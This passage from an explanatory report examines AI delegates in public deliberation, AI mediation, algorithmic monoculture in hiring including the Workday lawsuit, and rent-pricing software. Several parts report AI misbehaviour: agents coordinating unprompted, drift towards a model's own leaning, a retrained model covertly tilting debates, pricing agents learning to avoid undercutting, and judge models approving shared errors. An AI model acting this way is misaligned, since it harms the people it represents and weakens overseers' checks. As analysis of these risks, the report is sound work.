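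Participants' preference for speaking in person doesn't seem to have come from inaccurate delegates, since their ratings of how accurately the delegates represented them explained virtually none of it. Some complained about a lack of agency, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants with less cooperative delegates liked the delegated process more relative to direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. They concede that the personas probably match no real population and that the budget task is too simple to show whether groups decided any better. They recommend using delegates to amplify human participation rather than replace it.

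### Drifting towards the model's opinion

A delegate can also distort a discussion without being instructed to, because the model it runs on is biased. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, then paired the agents in debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", showed what the model tended to say without a political role. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over 40 debates.

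The agent without a political role barely changed its position, while the partisan agents moved towards it, mostly in the first round. It leaned towards the Democratic position on every topic but immigration, so the Republican agents moved much further. When it favoured neither side, the partisans met near the middle. The model's own leaning therefore determined who compromised. The partisans drifted in the same direction even when that agent was absent.

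Agents that shared a party also changed their views. Two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other. By contrast, when researchers in England put human Labour or Conservative supporters into like-minded groups, the discussions increased polarisation.

To check that the model was responsible, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed it but kept the agents' life stories the same. They asked an agent with a Republican role 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. In new debates, all the agents, including the Democrats, shifted towards the Republican view. On racism, the rating of the agent without a political role fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how much of the model the training could alter. An additional training method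 brought it down to 0.4.

This experiment suggests that a company supplying delegates to a whole city could tilt the city's debates by retraining one model. Each resident's instructions would stay the same, so checking the instructions would not reveal the change.

However, the models in the experiment are now very old, and the agents rated their own attitudes. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out that self-rating can amplify a model's biases and suggests using a separate model as judge. It also cites work by Wang and colleagues in which agents in simulated social networks formed echo chambers, so agents do not drift towards the centre in every setting.

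The delegate study is an indirect check on newer models. Budgets ended up closer to a persona's wishes when the persona had a delegate, so the delegates did not all simply revert to what their models preferred. But the difference was a modest six points, and a proper test of drift would need to compare the results with what each model would have chosen if it represented nobody, which Anthis and colleagues do not report.

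### The naming game

Drift starts from a leaning that a tester can find by questioning one agent. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reported a bias that is harder to find. The paper studied conventions, arbitrary habits that a group shares, such as shaking hands or bowing. The agents in its experiment played the naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people settle on a common word without anyone in charge.

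In the standard version, 24 agents run on the same model. The software picks two of them at random and gives each the rules, a list of ten letters in shuffled order, and a record of its last five encounters. Each agent then names a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each adds the result to its record, and the software picks another pair. The agents do not know that they belong to a population, and they earn points only for matching their current partner.

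At first the agents mostly failed to match. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one spread until every agent used it. Populations running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter by the fifteenth population-wide round, while those on the older Llama 2 took longer. Agents also reached agreement in populations of up to 200 and when choosing from all 26 letters.

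If the choice were arbitrary, each letter would win about equally often, but some won far more than others. This is partly because individual agents prefer A from the start when the whole alphabet is available, so the group settles on A. Ashery and colleagues therefore studied a game with only two letters, Q and M, where an agent with no record showed no significant preference for either.

Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second. Agents that had matched their partner's letter almost always kept their own, and those that had not almost always switched. In the third encounter, the share of M rose to 56.3%, largely because of agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. As more agents chose M, others were more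 likely to match when they played it, and so they kept it. With Llama 3, M won all 40 games.

The effect was stronger for some pairs of names than for others. X beat Y in all 40 games and "Alice" beat "Bob" in all 40, but F beat J in only 24, which could easily happen by chance. Each agent also reacts lopsidedly to a mixed record, so it is slightly misleading to say that no single agent has the bias. Ashery and colleagues found this by showing one model different records. A tester who looked only at first choices would miss it, so safety tests of delegates should include the histories that agents are likely to build up with one another.

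Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models had seen the naming game in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model can recognise a game and still take its instructions literally, and that agents can only converge by adapting to the choices they encounter. The objection may partly explain why agents converge, since a model that remembered the game would know that players are supposed to agree. It explains less well why they agree on M. Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement when the names were random strings of six characters, which a model is unlikely to have seen used as names in the game.

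### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tested how stable a convention is. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only successful games with one name. Then they added agents that always used the other name. If there were enough of these committed agents, the rest switched to the other name.

The share of committed agents required varied widely between models. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, 2%, or about one agent, was enough to overturn the weaker name. With Llama 2, the committed group sometimes had to be a majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people have suggested a threshold of about 25%.

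The 2% figure deserves caution because the Llama 3 agents in this test remembered only their last three encounters, so a few bad results could erase everything they knew about the old convention. The agents were also identical, met at random and had nothing at stake beyond the choice of a letter. Delegates in a real consultation would have different instructions and would argue about matters on which people disagree. Still, because the results varied between models, an organiser trying to protect a discussion among delegates from infiltration could not assume that a safe threshold for one model would be safe for another.

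### Rules without an author

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) draws a political question from the naming game. He borrows a distinction from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who called a representative the actor and the person represented the author. If I authorise an agent to book a room, I am the author of the booking, and it binds me. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they may also settle on standard terms and on what counts as a serious offer. Nobody authorised those terms, even though people authorised each deal. In a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that was not designed to test coordination, agents coordinated without being told to.

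When agents settle the terms, most people see only the outcome. People manage to live with human customs, which have no author either, but they take part in those customs, notice when they cause problems and can refuse to follow them in public. Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide powers among several institutions, as financial markets do. His practical test is whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

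The publicity requirement runs into the same difficulty, because citizens can't establish who authorised a rule if nobody did. The organisers of a consultation could publish the delegates' discussions, and a reader might notice a habit that had formed among the delegates. Such a habit would be much harder to notice in a marketplace with millions of private exchanges.

### A mediator for human groups

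AI can also help people reach agreement without standing in for them. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, drafts statements that a group of people might all endorse. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Several of its makers describe the system and its limits in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

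In the experiments, people in small groups each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates. The system then used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and put forward the statements that did best.

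The people then ranked the statements themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, ranked a set of revised statements and chose between the winners of the two rankings. The whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine produced its statements in seconds rather than minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with a demographically representative British sample and again found that groups moved closer together on certain topics. By removing parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

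Tessler and colleagues describe several limits. Language models do not follow fixed rules, so participants can't easily tell whether a statement represents them faithfully, which could undermine its legitimacy. The system gave majorities and minorities roughly proportionate weight in the first statements but gave minorities too much weight after the criticisms. It does not gather opinions or manage a live conversation, so somebody else has to make sure that the right people are present and heard. The experiments involved small groups, and the researchers hope to explore mass deliberation.

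Designers also have to choose how to count the predicted preferences. Suppose five people would give one statement scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Adding up the scores favours the first statement, by 37 to 34. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's score favours the second, by 6 to 1. Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up scores would reward people who exaggerate, which is one reason the Habermas Machine uses rankings. They see the choice of rule as a transparent way to build in fairness. The choice also gives power to whoever makes it, though citizens can at least inspect a voting rule and argue about it, which they cannot do with a delegate's tendency to defer to longer messages.

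### Who makes the decision

One of the Habermas Machine's models predicts how each person would vote, which makes it somewhat like a set of delegates. But real people then rank the statements themselves and can say that the prediction was wrong. If an organiser skipped this stage to save time and published the winner of the simulated election, the mediator would become a set of delegates.

A delegate system could instead send the Policy Writer's draft, with the main arguments, back to the people represented for them to amend or reject. Some systems may do this. But delegates are meant to save people effort, and a busy person who receives forty drafts a month will probably approve them without reading.

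Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should mediate deliberation but leave the judgement to people. They want it to summarise contributions, translate, moderate and help people express themselves. In their view, people gain empathy and change their preferences only by engaging with one another. They accept that this makes deliberation slow, and think AI should make information easier to get without trying to speed up the thinking.

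Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar take a less restrictive view. They hold that democracy needs both participation and delegation. People who take part learn from experience, show how strongly they support a cause and reduce the risk that intermediaries will water down what they want. Delegating to legislators, agencies and lawyers provides the expertise and division of labour that a complicated society needs. People also differ in how much politics they want in their lives, and a democracy should leave them some choice. Since citizens already delegate to so many others, Lazar and Cuéllar see no decisive reason to rule out AI agents.

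They propose agents for three kinds of work. Some would help people think, by finding information for a decision, sorting what they see online, or reminding them of their long-term goals. Others would protect people from surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks. The rest would act as advocates, for instance by helping someone resist an abusive lawsuit or representing a community in talks it has no staff for. An advocate could also help scattered customers act together against a powerful company.

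All of this depends on agents that serve only the people they represent, and the drift experiments give some reason to doubt that instructions alone will make them do so. Lazar and Cuéllar are encouraged that many companies can train advanced models and that the cost of running them is falling, which should keep citizens from having to depend on one company's goodwill. Citizens may plausibly have a choice of supplier, but so few model families underlie the leading agents that delegates from different suppliers may still share one model's leanings and tend to make the same errors.

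Lazar and Cuéllar also set firm limits on the role of agents. Agents may help to include people whom politics neglects, but an agent that speaks for an excluded minority is a poor substitute for the presence of its members. Agents may suggest common ground, but a shared agenda is valuable partly because citizens come to see one another's interests while making it. The limits are strictest for binding decisions. The losers have reason to accept a result when they can see how it was reached and can challenge it, so the procedure should be simple. Ordinary citizens would not be able to understand a model even with full access to its inner workings.

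### An accurate result that nobody discussed

Even if engineers solved the problems of drift and unequal influence, and delegates reliably produced the decision their principals would have reached, it would still be unclear which views the delegates should represent. Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so the views they hold beforehand are not the right standard.

A nurse might tell her AI delegate that 60% of the privacy budget should go towards limiting government surveillance. Another delegate then argues convincingly that collecting less data would protect people better. If the nurse's delegate stays at 60%, it represents her interview faithfully, but the argument has no effect. If it moves to 40%, it is predicting that the argument would have persuaded her. Even if that prediction is right, she has never heard the argument, so she may be angry about the result and will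 still hold her original opinion at the next election.

The delegate study offers some evidence that people can learn without speaking. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and by 13.9 when they sent a delegate. Part of both changes may be noise, since people seldom divide a budget exactly the same way twice. The small difference suggests that speaking adds only a little for people who are paying attention, as these participants were because the researchers asked them for ratings throughout. A person who sends delegates to dozens of consultations to save time will not be following them all.

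A group may also lose ideas when agents deliberate for its members. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who deliberate come up with new solutions as well as combining what each of them already knew. A delegate that has interviewed a heating engineer for five minutes can report that he thinks a target is unworkable, but it may not know about the installation problem he would have remembered when somebody else described their house.

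Supporters of delegates can fairly reply that most people don't deliberate now. Without a delegate, a parent who works night shifts often has no voice at all, and an imperfect delegate may be better than that. Elected representatives also debate in people's absence, and few citizens think a law is illegitimate because they didn't discuss each clause. But a representative has to defend the decision in public and can lose the next election. A delegate agent faces neither check, and a person who dismisses it may get a replacement that runs on the same model.

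How much people should delegate therefore depends partly on how much time they have. At 15 minutes per question, using a mediator for 100 questions a year would take 25 hours, which is too much for many people. They could take part themselves in the few questions they care about most and send a delegate to the rest. That would work better if the organisers published what the delegates had agreed and gave people time to object before it took effect.

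## Many employers using the same screening models

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by one company, Workday, and that every employer turned him down. He is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools put applicants like him at a disadvantage wherever employers use them. More than 15,000 people have since joined the part of the case that concerns age. No court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

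Each employer that turned Mobley down was filling its own vacancy separately, unlike the members of a consultation, who decide together. But if many employers use the same model, or very similar ones, their judgements can become alike without anyone intending it. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single disease.

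### The case against Workday

Mobley alleged that he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour later, according to Judge Rita Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He also alleged that, while working for Hewlett Packard on a contract, he applied for a job there with requirements that matched the work he was already doing, and was rejected the next month. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application, but an employer could have set a simple rule, such as requiring a certificate, that rejects applicants just as quickly without any AI.

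Lin allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday is the employers' agent in the legal sense, a party that acts on another's behalf. Workday's tools score and sort applications, and nothing in the case suggests that they are AI agents. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate and that it was an employment agency. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its designers intended.

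In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his case. Workday had objected that employers use its features differently and can switch them off. Lin answered that the system's effect on people over 40 is a common question, which the court can settle for all of them at once even if employers give its recommendations different weight. She added that if the software only applied criteria the employer had chosen, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable. The standard of proof at this stage was low, and the ruling only let people learn about the case and join it. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

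Workday has since failed several times to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the age claims, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

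A Workday spokesperson said in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that customers keep full control of hiring and that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The applicants cannot check the test results because, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney–client privilege protects the bias-testing data. If screening on this scale counts as governing, this secrecy is hard to reconcile with Lazar's publicity requirement.

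ITPro also reported prematurely that a class action would go ahead. The plaintiffs have asked Lin to certify classes that could cover millions of applicants, and she will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the law firm Duane Morris reports that an expert for the plaintiffs found that the gap in rejections between Black applicants and others was more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and that the gap for women was more than 15.

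These standard deviations measure how unlikely a gap is to arise by chance, and with enough applicants even a small gap can be many standard deviations wide. If employers rejected 90% of half a million people in one group and 91% of half a million in another, the difference would be about 17 standard deviations. The size and cause of the gap matter at least as much as its statistical significance. Workday replies that the expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age at all, because the data contained no ages.

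Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes another of Workday's arguments. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail everywhere, so a person who sends hundreds will be rejected by both kinds of employer even if the features hurt their chances. A better test would compare how often similar applicants reached an interview with the features on and with them off.

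The parties also dispute how similar the employers' judgements are. The plaintiffs say Workday applied common screening logic across its customers. Workday says two different companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says most customers never used one of the features, which compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent...*, a translated Reuters report. If Workday is right, the case involves less monoculture than the number of its customers suggests.

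Even if the plaintiffs won on every claim, they would have proved discrimination against groups, which is a different harm from monoculture. A tool could treat every race and age group equally and still reject the same people at every employer, perhaps because their CVs have an unusual layout. Those people would have a serious grievance but probably no claim under laws that protect people by race, sex, age or disability.

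### How shared mistakes add up

If three lenders are each wrong one time in ten, sharing a model makes it 100 times more likely that all three are wrong about the same applicant than if their errors were independent. The effect is far larger with ten employers. Suppose each wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject the same suitable applicant only about once in ten million cases. If they all follow one model, all ten will reject 20% of suitable applicants.

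Either way, applicants get two wrongful rejections on average (10 × 0.2). With independent errors, about 77% of applicants get between one and three, and almost everyone still has employers who would take them. With a shared model, 80% of applicants get none and the remaining 20% get all ten.

Even occasional reliance on a shared model greatly increases the share of suitable applicants who are rejected everywhere. If all ten employers followed the model for the same randomly chosen tenth of applicants and judged everyone else independently, about 2% of suitable applicants would still be rejected by all ten. That is almost 200,000 times the share if the employers judged every applicant independently.

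Shared models can also make groups worse at deciding. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, when a group votes on a question with a right answer, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

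The group loses nearly all of its advantage well before every member copies the same source. If six of the eleven follow one source, they form a majority and the other five votes can't change the result. If only five follow it and six judge independently, the majority is right about 62% of the time. A hiring panel or city council could lose most of the benefit of its size in the same way if several members asked the same chatbot about a candidate or a new rule before meeting, even though it would still seem to outsiders to have heard eleven opinions.

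### A better algorithm and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, that employers may adopt a shared screening model even if it leads to worse decisions.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which the firms cannot see. Each firm can have the candidates ranked by its own recruiters or by an algorithm available to both. Both methods make random errors, but the algorithm makes fewer. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

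The following example uses invented numbers. Three people apply for a job. Ana is outstanding, and Ben and Carla are equally ordinary, so all that matters to a firm is whether it hires Ana. A firm's recruiters rank her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A firm with no competitor should prefer the algorithm.

If both firms use recruiters, the first firm to choose hires Ana 50% of the time. Otherwise it hires Ben or Carla, and the second firm chooses between Ana and the remaining candidate. The second firm's recruiters pick Ana if they ranked her first (a 50% chance) or second behind the person already hired (a 15% chance), so the second firm hires her in 65% of these cases. One of the two firms therefore hires Ana 50% + (50% × 65%) = 82.5% of the time.

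If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list. One of them hires Ana unless she is last on the list, so she gets a job in 80% of cases. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, yet together the firms do worse, because the second firm no longer independently assesses a candidate whom the first has missed.

The table gives the probability that a firm hires Ana, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

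| | Its rival uses recruiters | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses recruiters | 41.25% | 38% |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 40% chance of hiring Ana instead of the 41.25% it had before. The sum of the two firms' chances is highest, at 85.5%, when one uses the algorithm and the other uses recruiters. But this arrangement won't last, because the firm with recruiters can raise its chance from 38% to 40% by switching to the algorithm.

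Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. A hiring committee with two vacancies would then do better to fill one and make a new ranking for the other than to hire the top two candidates from a single ranking. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since a good candidate is then more likely to still be available.

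The theorem shows that some more accurate algorithm will have this effect, but many others will not. If the algorithm in the example put Ana last only 10% of the time, the two firms would hire her in 90% of cases and there would be no reason to prefer the recruiters. The loss in the original example is also small, at 2.5 percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a mathematical limit on losses in similar hiring markets and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to their overall welfare.

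Kleinberg and Raghavan measure "welfare" as the total value of the people hired, which counts only what employers gain. A market in which firms always overlook the same good candidates could score almost as well as one in which everybody gets a chance, as long as the firms find other good people.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

The calculations so far compare complete independence with complete copying, and real models fall somewhere between the two. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues investigated whether monoculture leads to outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get the same result from one decision-maker after another. They studied the hypothesis that systems built from shared components tend to produce similar results. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*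 (2025), using more than 350 language models.

The researchers took most of their data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. One had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had the answers of 71 models to 14,042. To test a task closer to hiring, the researchers asked 20 models from five companies to rate how well each of 60 CVs fitted each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers also rated 450 of these pairs by hand, as a standard for judging the models' ratings.

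Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, they matched 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On the leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly mentioned a connection.

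Comparing the models' agreement with random guessing somewhat overstates how much they share, because some of the agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. The wrong options in a multiple-choice test are not equally tempting, and students who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones.

The differences between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair on a leaderboard faced the same questions. Models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often than models from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design that developers build several models on, added another 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard, the only one with suitable data. In the CV ratings, the effect of a shared developer was small enough to be due to chance.

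More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models did, which is six times the effect of a shared developer. On the larger leaderboard, the difference was 5 points, slightly less than the effect of a shared developer. The CV ratings showed the same pattern. This makes it harder for employers to avoid monoculture by buying from different companies, since they will all want an accurate model. The models in the study are now old, and if the pattern has continued, today's much better models may be even more alike in the mistakes they still make.

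Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms with the same job description each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the share who got no interview from any firm would have fallen to 0.3% with 20 firms (0.75^20). With language models, it stayed at around 20%. If all 20 firms had used the same ranking, it would have been 75%, because the same quarter of applicants would have received every interview.

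Some of the people whom every model rejected were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% does not consist entirely of mistakes. Even 20 excellent recruiters would all reject an accountant who applied for a nursing job, whereas firms that rank people at random ignore merit. Real firms also have different vacancies, which should spread the interviews more widely. The simulation is good evidence that switching to a variety of models does not produce anything like independent decisions. It is weaker evidence that language models shut out a larger number of suitable people than human recruiters would, because it included no human recruiters.

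### When a shared model may be better

Human recruiters aren't independent either. Many value the same universities, distrust the same career gaps and feel more comfortable with people like themselves. In the example with Ana, if the recruiters at both firms always produced the same ranking, she would go unhired only when they ranked her last. One of the firms would hire her in 80% of cases, the same as with the shared algorithm. The disadvantage of a shared algorithm therefore depends on how much recruiters differ, which Kleinberg and Raghavan assume rather than measure.

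Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's responses did. This may not hold for hiring, because creative tasks reward originality, while recruiters reading CVs often try to apply the same criteria. A convincing study would give the same applications to many recruiters and many models, then compare how often each group unanimously rejected people who later did the job well.

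Screening models can also learn people's biases. If developers train a tool on past hiring decisions, and most of the recruiters who made them disliked career gaps, the tool may learn to mark applicants down for gaps. Those applicants could previously hope to find a recruiter who didn't mind, but if every employer adopts the tool, it would mark them down wherever they apply.

A shared model may still be so much better than human judgement that it justifies the loss of variety. In the jury example, a single model that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, and it would take seventeen such judges to match it. A shared model can also be better for hiring if the aim is to reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose that ten employers who each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants switch to a shared model that wrongly rejects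 only 5%. A suitable applicant who applies to all ten would then be wrongly rejected 0.5 times on average, down from two.

But 5% of suitable applicants will now be rejected by all ten employers, up from one in ten million. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for one person to be rejected ten times than for ten people to be rejected once each. For people who need a job, it is surely far worse, because someone wrongly rejected by two employers can still try the other eight, while someone rejected by all ten may have to leave the profession. The employers have little reason to weigh this, because each sees only that it is making fewer mistakes.

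*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can keep the information that comes from using varied algorithms. A vendor could combine the rankings of many different algorithms into one, called an ensemble, and supply it to every employer. In the paper's simulations, a shared ensemble chose the best candidates most reliably, independent algorithms were a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The ordinary shared algorithm used only one estimate of each candidate, while the other two approaches used many separate estimates.

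This is a strong objection to the claim that monoculture must make decisions less accurate. In practice, though, an ensemble helps only if its algorithms' errors differ enough to cancel out, and the measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that the errors of good language models may not. An ensemble also doesn't solve the other problems of monoculture. If every employer receives the same list, the people at the bottom still have no other employer to turn to, and whoever runs the ensemble has considerable power over who gets work.

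Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the study of correlated errors, have examined what happens when applicants can choose between offers. Their results are mixed. When employers share a ranking, the highest-ranked applicants get offers from many employers and can take the job they like most. The number of jobs doesn't change, so about as many people find work as with independent rankings, and applicants may on average end up in jobs they prefer. Suppose ten employers have one vacancy each. With a shared ranking, the top applicant can choose between all ten jobs, the next can choose between the remaining nine, and so on. With independent rankings, the employers spread their first offers over more people, many of whom get only one.

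*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* reports that Peng and Garg's results suggest monoculture can be arbitrarily worse for social welfare than a variety of algorithms. The paper disputes how much this matters in practice. It argues that if firms can rationally decide whether to adopt a common technology, having that option can cause only a modest loss. This assumes that firms know how good the technology is, but an employer rarely finds out what became of the people it turned down, so it may go on using a poor model for years.

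Even if applicants gained on average, those near the bottom of the shared ranking would get no offers. The gain would go to the people at the top, who could choose among more offers because every employer's list ranks them highly.

### Several vendors, second opinions and lotteries

The obvious remedy is more vendors, and in principle it works well. Suppose the two firms competing for Ana bought equally accurate algorithms with independent errors. One of them would hire her in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when they shared a single algorithm. Each firm's chance of hiring her would rise from 40% to 44%, so employers that compete for the same people have some incentive to avoid their rivals' vendor.

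Using more than one vendor helps only to the extent that the vendors' errors differ. If ten employers are divided between two vendors that each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and the errors are independent, 4% of suitable applicants will be rejected by all ten. If half of the people wrongly rejected by one vendor are also wrongly rejected by the other, the share is 10%. If both vendors build their products on the same underlying model, as many agent developers do, the share could be close to 20%. Employers would need to know what a product is built on and how its mistakes compare with those of other products, and they can't learn either from its price or accuracy score.

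An employer could instead ask a second model to check the first. Kim and colleagues tested something similar by having models mark other models' answers. Each judging model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large for models from the same company. A second model could therefore approve the mistaken rejections that a person most needed to review.

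Adding randomness is cheaper, but its effect depends on where it is added. Many language models have a setting called temperature, and raising it makes their output more varied. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Manish Raghavan on competitions that reward being both accurate and different from one's rivals. He found that raising the temperature can be better than using the most accurate model in the ordinary way. They also cite a study by Wu and colleagues, who found that changing the temperature or the instructions did not fix the sameness of code written by a language model. Raising the temperature can change the wording without changing the recommendation, so an employer might get ten differently phrased reports that all favor the same candidate.

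A lottery avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment. Suppose that ten employers share a model that wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, and that each employer also interviews 5% of rejected applicants, drawn at random. A wrongly rejected applicant then has about a 40% chance of at least one interview, and the share of suitable applicants who get no interview falls from 20% to 12%. The employers would also see how some of the people the model rejected perform. However, many of the interviews would go to unsuitable people, and an employer that ran a lottery alone would take on that whole burden while giving each rejected applicant only a one-in-twenty chance of an interview.

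Human recruiters can do the same job better if they know what to look for. If a recruiter at each of the ten employers reads the rejected applications and rescues one in ten of the suitable applicants, and the recruiters judge independently, the share of suitable applicants rejected by all ten employers falls from 20% to 7%. Workday says that its customers' recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. They provide this protection only to the extent that they read the low-scoring applications instead of trusting the scores. An AI agent that ranked the applications, sent the rejections and booked the interviews on its own would take the recruiters out of the process, and the share would return to 20% even though the model was no less accurate.

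## Landlords who share pricing software

Landlords can gain when they all ask a high rent, because renters then have nowhere cheaper to go, whereas employers gain nothing when they all turn down the same applicant. The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. Renters and prosecutors have accused it of helping competing landlords keep rents up. RealPage denies this, and the main cases have been settled or are ongoing.

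Pricing software can push prices above the competitive level in at least three ways. Firms can agree to charge more and use the software to carry out the agreement. They can all hire one vendor, whose software uses private data from every firm and moves their prices in the same direction. Or each firm can run its own pricing agent, without an agreement or a shared vendor, and the agents can learn to avoid undercutting one another because it is unprofitable. The accusations against RealPage and its customers concern agreements and a common vendor. The evidence about independent agents comes mostly from laboratory experiments.

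### How the software recommended a rent

RealPage has sold three rent-setting products: YieldStar, the newer AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought in 2017. Landlords who used YieldStar gave RealPage data that competitors normally hide from one another. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, this data included occupancy, lease renewals, discounts and the rents they charged. The Justice Department's complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) alleges that the software used rivals' private data, including their future occupancy, to price individual apartments. RealPage says that LRO had no access to this data.

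The software recommended a rent for each available apartment every day. According to *DOJ Takes Aim at RealPage*, a summary of the complaint by the advocacy group More Perfect Union, the software calculated a market minimum and maximum for each apartment, never recommended less than the minimum, and regularly recommended more than the maximum.

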